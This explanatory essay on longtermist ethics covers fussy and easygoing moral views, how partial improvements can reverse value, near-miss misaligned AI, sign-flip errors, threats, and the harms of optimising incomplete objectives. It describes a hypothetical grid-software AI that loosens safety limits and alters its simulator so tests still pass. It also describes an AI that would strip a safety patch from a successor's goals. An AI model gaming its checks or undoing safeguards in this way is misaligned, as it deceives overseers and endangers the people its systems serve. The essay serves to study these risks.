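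"A single blow and all value shatters," he wrote, though he added that not every blow would do this. In the product model, this means that only some of the things people value multiply the rest, and losing one of the others would reduce the total value much less.

Yudkowsky is concerned with agents whose goals leave something out. Suppose a mind divides one unit of resources between pleasure, p, and novelty, n, and that the true value of the result is 4np, which is highest at 1 when each gets half. If the mind cares only about pleasure and pursues it relentlessly, it spends nothing on novelty, because it can use every bit of the resources for pleasure, and the value is 0. If it is less thorough and leaves 0.3 for novelty, the value is 0.84. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that contented people making ordinary decisions could also lose most of the achievable value, so their argument does not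 depend on an agent of this kind.

The two claims also differ in how bad the outcome is. Yudkowsky describes dull, pointless futures containing nothing that anyone would miss, whereas a future with a low score on MacAskill's scale may still be wonderful.

Yudkowsky's evidence is a set of thought experiments, which persuade only people who share his judgments about them. Someone who believes that only happiness matters might consider an eternity of one perfect experience close to ideal. On that view, leaving boredom out of the mind's goals would make the future little or no worse. Whether losing one value ruins the future and how hard a near-best future is to reach both depend on which moral view is correct.

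### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures count as close to the best under it, and fussy if only a narrow range do. More precisely, a view is fussy if futures that are mostly great by its standards are very unlikely, for instance with a probability below 1 percent, given survival and no more effort than people make today to bring about the best outcome.

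Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace, with a restored natural world and little suffering among animals. Most people would probably call this future mostly-great. However, a view on which value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people put to good use is very fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Most ways of using those resources may also be far less valuable than the best way.

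The obvious alternative is that value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this makes little practical difference if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, because the universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve is almost a straight line.

On a view that puts a low limit on the value humanity itself can add, the common-sense utopia would look much better. But if the view limits the value of good things and bad things separately, a civilization spread across the reachable universe might fail to be mostly-great because it contained a single star system's worth of bad things.

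The remaining views subtract the bad from the good, then apply a limit to the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that these views can be easygoing, but find them implausible. Such views imply that a future with a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things and one common-sense utopia would be mostly-great, while the same future without the utopia would be no better than extinction.

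Their argument works by elimination, but the fussy views that remain also have strange implications. If value grows with resources, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of the common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that such views can seem fanatical and that their own conclusion is not intuitively obvious, but they think the theoretical problems with easygoing views outweigh these concerns. Someone who trusts direct judgments about gambles more than theories of how to add up value could reasonably conclude the opposite, especially since those gambles define the scale.

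Fussiness and reversals are separate properties. A view that multiplies many independent factors is fussy but has no reversals. The polluting monopoly has two reversals, although even its worst case scores 64 percent. An easygoing reformer therefore still needs to know how institutions interact, and a fussy one may be able to make steady progress while remaining far from the best.

The percentages are hard to combine for people who are unsure which moral view is right. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.01 percent of the best feasible future on a view with no upper limit on value, and 80 percent on each of two views with an upper limit. Giving the three views equal weight produces an average of about 53 percent, but using that average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view, which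 Moorhouse and MacAskill call an arbitrary choice. On that assumption, people who learned in the 1920s how large the universe is would have had to give the view without a limit less than a billionth of its earlier weight in decisions about outcomes of a fixed size.

The method used to compare moral views can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, which has a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one, which has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future but a much higher risk of disaster. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view strongly favors the cautious option. Comparing the views in pairs, by looking for outcomes where the stakes seem the same on both, strongly favors the ambitious one.

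The percentage can change just as much, depending on how much is at stake on each view. Suppose someone is evenly divided between the view without limits and one of the views with an upper limit. If the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on both views, the common-sense utopia is worth about 40 percent of the best feasible future. If that difference matters a hundred times more on the view without limits, the utopia is worth less than 1 percent.

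## When a nearly right future could be worse than a more distant one

In the product model, every factor lies between 0 and 1, so improving a future in one respect never makes it worse. That changes if a factor can be negative. Let R be the resources a civilization commands and q the value it gets from each unit of them. The value of its future, with extinction at 0, is then

V = R × q

The ideal future has plenty of resources and uses them well. Here are four possible futures, one of which meets both conditions.

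| | Uses resources well (q = 1) | Uses resources badly (q = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Small civilization (R = 1) | 1 | −0.2 |
| Large civilization (R = 100) | 100 | −20 |

A small civilization that uses its resources badly becomes much worse if it grows, even though growth meets one more of the ideal's conditions. Raising q never causes such a reversal in this model, because R is never negative.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) describes such a danger. If humanity survives but doesn't reach a utopia, space colonization, whether by humans or by AI with the wrong goals, could produce suffering on a cosmic scale.

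Whether q is negative depends partly on moral views. Suppose a civilization uses 99 percent of its resources for good lives, worth 1 per unit, and 1 percent for lives of torment. If each unit used for torment is worth −10, q is 0.89. If it is worth −200, q is −1.01. People who agree on every fact about this civilization could therefore disagree about whether it should expand.

People who don't know q can use its average, as long as growth doesn't affect how well a civilization uses its resources. If q has a 90 percent chance of being 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of being −1, its average is −0.01. Expansion would then probably turn out well, but it would still lower the expected value of the future.

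### Near misses

Brian Tomasik argues on his website Reducing Suffering that an AI whose goals differ slightly from what its designers intended could plausibly cause much more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with human values. He calls the slightly misaligned AI a near miss.

The usual example of an indifferent AI is one that turns everything into paperclips. It would kill everyone, but it might have little reason to create new beings that can suffer. An AI that nearly shared human values would want to create many beings like us, and a mistake about what they need could make their lives terrible. Both AIs would control vast resources, but q might be close to 0 for the first and well below 0 for the second.

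In one of Tomasik's two examples, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands what a happy mind is, so the creatures suffer from severe mental illness. In the other, which he calls a toy example, the AI has a perfect account of human values, but an error reverses its sign, so the AI makes the universe as bad as possible by those values. The more precisely people had specified their values, the worse the result would be.

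A slip in an email had a similar structure. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked whether a message warning of hackers was genuine. A colleague replied that it was "legitimate" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The message was an attack, and the hackers got into the account. A reply of gibberish would have been further from what he meant to write, but it would have done no harm.

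Tomasik thinks people who want to minimize suffering have special reason to worry that an AI's goal could be reversed by a sign error. He supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that opposed suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while the same AI with its goal reversed would create as much suffering as possible. If the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, giving an AI this goal would increase expected suffering.

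He calls this calculation simplistic, and nobody has measured either of the quantities in it. If the default outcome contained a thousandth of the possible suffering, the goal would be worth the risk as long as the chance of reversal was no more than one in a thousand. Designers can also guard against simple sign errors by using error-correcting memory or having independent teams specify the goals. The misunderstood minds are harder to guard against because no single slip causes them, but they would contain much less suffering than a universe designed for torment.

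If near misses are a serious danger, alignment research could make things worse before it makes them better. Tomasik compares the risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0 and 100 percent and highest somewhere in between. The risk of a near miss is likewise highest between no alignment research, when nobody comes close enough to human values for a near miss, and perfect research, when nobody misses them.

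In a simple model of the value of such research, the research gives designers a probability *a* of making an AI care about human values at all, and an independent probability, also *a*, of getting the details right. An aligned AI is worth 1, a near miss −1 and an indifferent AI 0.

| a | Chance of a near miss | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 6% | −0.125 |
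| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 19% | 56% | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The first steps lower the expected value, but it starts to rise at a = 0.25, even though near misses are still becoming more likely, because further research also makes success more likely. If a near miss were only a tenth as bad as success is good, the expected value would start to rise at about 0.05. More research can therefore be worthwhile even when it makes a near miss more likely.

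The argument also assumes that an indifferent AI would cause little suffering, which Tomasik himself doubts. Such an AI might simulate people or animals in agony if that helped its calculations, and nothing in its goals would discourage it. An AI that nearly shared human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony. Many near misses might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that they created very little of it. Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall, and he would rather see research on how to avoid them than a change in the total amount of alignment research.

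There is no direct evidence about near misses by AIs powerful enough to shape the long-term future, because no such AI exists. Tomasik relies on human analogies instead. For example, some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, so traders trap animals to sell to them, and many of the animals are injured or die. This trade exists only because people care about animals. Even so, Tomasik presumes that concern for animals prevents more suffering today than it causes.

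### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky advises keeping an AI's design far from any design that could cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, which he defines as an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. An AI that contains our exact value function, V, differs by only a minus sign from an AI that maximizes −V, so the design whose goals most resemble the ideal is also close to the worst possible design.

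Yudkowsky considers a patch in which designers add a harmless event to the AI's goals, such as the appearance of a particular string of characters on a piece of paper, and rate it as the worst thing that can happen. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper instead of torment. He rejects this patch because a capable AI would notice that the event is a danger only because its own goals single it out. It would then have a reason to leave the event out of the goals of any successor it built.

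His preferred solution is to give an early AI a limited task and no complete account of human values. If people train it on examples, they should label death and everything worse than death the same way, as "bad". A sign error could still make such an AI deadly, but it could not use its goals to find outcomes worse than death.

The drawback of this safeguard is that an AI that gives the same label to an outcome worth 0 and one worth −100 has no reason to prefer the first when one of them must happen. The safeguard is worthwhile only if such choices are less of a danger than sign errors and similar faults. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate either danger, but he explains why designers cannot treat ordinary extinction the same way. He argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close in design to one that would destroy it, whereas outcomes worse than death are a narrow target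 that designers can more easily avoid.

### Threats

Identifying what an agent most wants to avoid also helps a blackmailer decide what to threaten. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that threats could undo much of the good that groups with different values might do by bargaining.

If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, they could strike a bargain in which the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would then get nearly everything it wants. The essay calls such bargains moral trade and describes them as the most promising route to a mostly-great future.

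Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Even a fairly small number of threats could matter a great deal if they are carried out. Suppose groups spend 98 percent of all resources well and 2 percent on carrying out threats. If a unit of harm counts as much as a unit of good, the future is worth 96 percent of its potential. If harm counts 50 times as much, the future is worth −2 percent.

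The loss therefore depends on the moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect threats to do the least damage on a view that limits how good a future can be, subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, and doesn't weigh bad things very heavily. Threats do much more damage if the view limits the value of good things and bad things separately. If it limits only the value of good things, the future would probably be worse than extinction, because bad things could keep adding up after the good ones had reached their limit.

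Threats and moral trade both need credible commitments. The essay suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, which would help groups trade even if they do not trust each other. The same technology could help Alice convince Bob that she will carry out her threat. Iron-clad commitments may therefore do harm without protection against threats, like one of the heart patient's two pills taken without the other.

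Threats may be rarer than these examples suggest, because a group that everyone knows will never give in is a poor target. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate how common threats would be, and say they have not looked into the problem in depth. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. Even threats that nobody carries out could do damage, since people with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

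### Objectives that leave something out

An AI could do harm by damaging whatever its objective omits, even without a reversed sign or an enemy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved an early theoretical result about this danger, first presented in 2020, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot an objective that rewards only some of them. The robot raises its score to the maximum or, if there is no maximum, keeps raising it forever.

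The features compete for limited resources. If the robot has used everything available, it can raise one feature only by lowering another, and lowering a feature omitted from its objective doesn't reduce its score. So if it ever settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum.

In one illustration, the value of an online platform is the sum of its levels of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of these levels can add up to at most 100, so the ideal is 5 of each, for a value of 20. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and wellbeing at about 6.4 each, for a value of 18.8. If an AI maximizes revenue plus engagement, lowering diversity and wellbeing equally, the platform's value first rises to 20, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and wellbeing drop to zero.

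Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their main theorem that the loss can be much greater than this. For any level of value, however low, the robot will push the world to that level or below if an omitted feature's minimum is low enough. They assume that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. More precisely, the possible states worth at least a given amount must form a closed and bounded set.

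Here is a simple case. Let x be a society's material goods and y the health of its environment, each measured from its ideal level. The resource constraint is x + y ≤ 0, and value is

V = 10 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

An AI with the objective "increase x" starts in a society that has too few goods and an unusually healthy environment.

| Goods, x | Environment, y | Value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 5.75 |
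| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | −2 | 5.75 |
| 5 | −5 | −22 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,014 |

The AI's first steps are improvements. Past the ideal, all the extra goods together can add at most 1 to the value, while each further unit of environmental damage does twice as much harm as the one before, so the value can fall without limit. If the environment could not fall below −3, the value would stop falling at about 1.9.

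The harm comes from the resource constraint, as in the three-good economy, rather than from an interaction between goods and the environment, because the value function is additively separable. The platform example has a built-in limit because its constraint uses squares, so a large negative level would use up resources just as a large positive one does. The theorem instead assumes that lowering a feature always frees resources for others, and it is hard to say how often this is true. A company can save money by polluting a river, but it can't save any more this way once the river is dead.

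In the limit, an objective that covers nine of ten valued features may give no more protection than one that covers a single feature, because optimizing either one can push value below any given level. But this doesn't show that a nearly complete objective is worse than a less complete one. Suppose each omitted feature has a fixed minimum, and the objective ranks the included features correctly when the omitted ones are at those minimums. In this model, unlike in Tomasik's argument, adding a feature to the objective can never lower the final value, because the robot could still leave that feature at its minimum.

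Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies, including having the robot keep every omitted feature constant. If its objective correctly values the other features given those fixed levels, any rise in its score is a real improvement. But this requires the robot to protect features that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for people to keep updating the objective, choosing at each stage the features for which a unit of resources adds the most value. With the society's goods at −2 and its environment at 2, a unit of resources adds 16 times as much value when spent on goods as on the environment, so "increase x" is a good objective. At the ideal, a unit adds the same value in either use, and people should change the objective or switch the AI off. To guarantee an improvement, the AI must not waste resources, must change the world slowly enough for people to respond and must not interfere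 with their ability to change its objective.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to any fixed objective that judges outcomes instead of actions. They ask how much information about human preferences such an objective must contain to be safe. In their model, outcomes below a threshold t count as catastrophic. Let b be the average value an AI achieves by maximizing an objective unrelated to what people want, plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the best chance that a capable AI has, on average, of producing any one specific outcome. The information required, in bits, is then at least

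[t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]/p

People must provide more information as p falls, because any one safe outcome they describe may turn out to be impossible. They need to describe enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be achievable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that people might need millions or billions of descriptions.

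The requirement is very sensitive to these guesses. If t is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are much rarer than this, or if p is much smaller. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but knowing the value of one group still reveals nothing about another.

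One example is an AI that runs software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. If the AI were incompetent, engineers would probably reject its changes.

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about human preferences is enough for an AI to do better by pursuing some objective than by acting blindly, provided it does not pursue that objective too hard. The society with too few goods follows the same pattern, since pursuing x helped up to a point. Developers already limit AIs in similar ways, such as by stopping training early or keeping a model close to an earlier version.

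This work strengthens the case against giving a very capable AI a fixed objective, but not the case that near misses are worse than indifference. The catastrophes in the theorem are futures about as bad as those that result from maximizing an unrelated objective, which have a value near 0 in the model. Marklund and colleagues also note that most known cases of existing AIs exploiting flaws in their objectives have been harmless, and that people could usually fix the objective afterwards.

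### Staying open to correction

Being able to fix mistakes can be worth more than starting with fewer of them. Lock-in takes that ability away from later generations. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, early lock-in could rule out a mostly-great future even if nearly everyone later wanted one.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming instead for a viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what such a future would look like. He compares it to the education of a teenager who has not chosen a career. He contrasts this aim with pursuing a utopia, which past generations repeatedly described in ways that now look appalling. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which gives no way to choose among the many large problems that superintelligent AI may bring at once.

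Whether an open state is better depends on how sure people are of their ideal. Imagine a society that can adopt a permanent constitution based on one moral view. The future will be worth 90 percent of the best achievable one if the view is right and 10 percent if it is wrong. If people are 70 percent confident in the view, the constitution's expected value is 66 percent of the best achievable future.

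The society could instead remain in an open state worth only 30 percent. From there it has a chance s of working out what is best and reaching 90 percent, a 10 percent chance of collapsing to 0, and otherwise stays at 30. If the future is long enough for the delay not to matter, the open state is worth

90s + 30(0.9 − s) = 27 + 60s

| Confidence in the moral view | Value of locking it in | Chance of correction that the open state needs |
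|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 38% |
| 70% | 66 | 65% |
| 90% | 82 | 92%, which is impossible |

The last figure is impossible because the risk of collapse limits s to 90 percent. A society that is 70 percent confident in its view should choose the open state if it has more than a 65 percent chance of correcting itself, even though the open state's present value is less than half as high. If the risk of collapse were 30 percent instead of 10, the society should lock in its view, because the open state would be worth only 63 even if the society always corrected itself when it avoided collapse.

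If a collapse led to a future worth −100 instead of 0, the society would need about an 82 percent chance of correction. A permanent safeguard that ruled out such a future but left everything else open would add 10 points to the value of waiting. An irreversible step can therefore be worth taking, and MacAskill wants the structures of a viatopia to be hard to overturn.

He suggests that a viatopia should have "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its people aimed for. He adapts the idea from Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. His examples include material abundance, technological capability, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe.

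Under the R × q model, some items on this list could make the future worse. Abundance and technology help people achieve their aims, which does harm if those aims are bad enough. MacAskill also lists conditions that would help society choose better aims, such as people having the ability and motivation to reflect on their values. If q might be negative, it would be safer to put those conditions in place first and expand later. But expanding later could also delay cures for diseases.

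### Improvements that help in most futures

Despite these dangers, most partial improvements look good across a wide range of futures. In the R × q model, a civilization that reduces suffering without changing its resources raises q, which is an improvement however large the civilization is. The reduction could make things worse overall only if it had some further effect, such as giving a blackmailer something new to threaten.

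Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that many different value systems share an interest in preventing astronomical suffering. That aim therefore depends less on a particular picture of the ideal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* accepts that the long-term effects of actions are very hard to predict, but argues that some efforts to prevent such suffering may have effects that are predictable and lasting enough. Tomasik worries about near misses but suspects that concern for suffering does good among people who can study these questions. He is less sure about writing it into the goals of an AI.

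Agreement on what counts as an improvement may not last, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with very different values want health and wealth today partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing diseases and ending extreme poverty. With much more advanced technology, the first might favor undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might regard that as a disaster. They could agree on many improvements before facing a choice that would bring one of them close to an ideal future and put the other's permanently out of reach.
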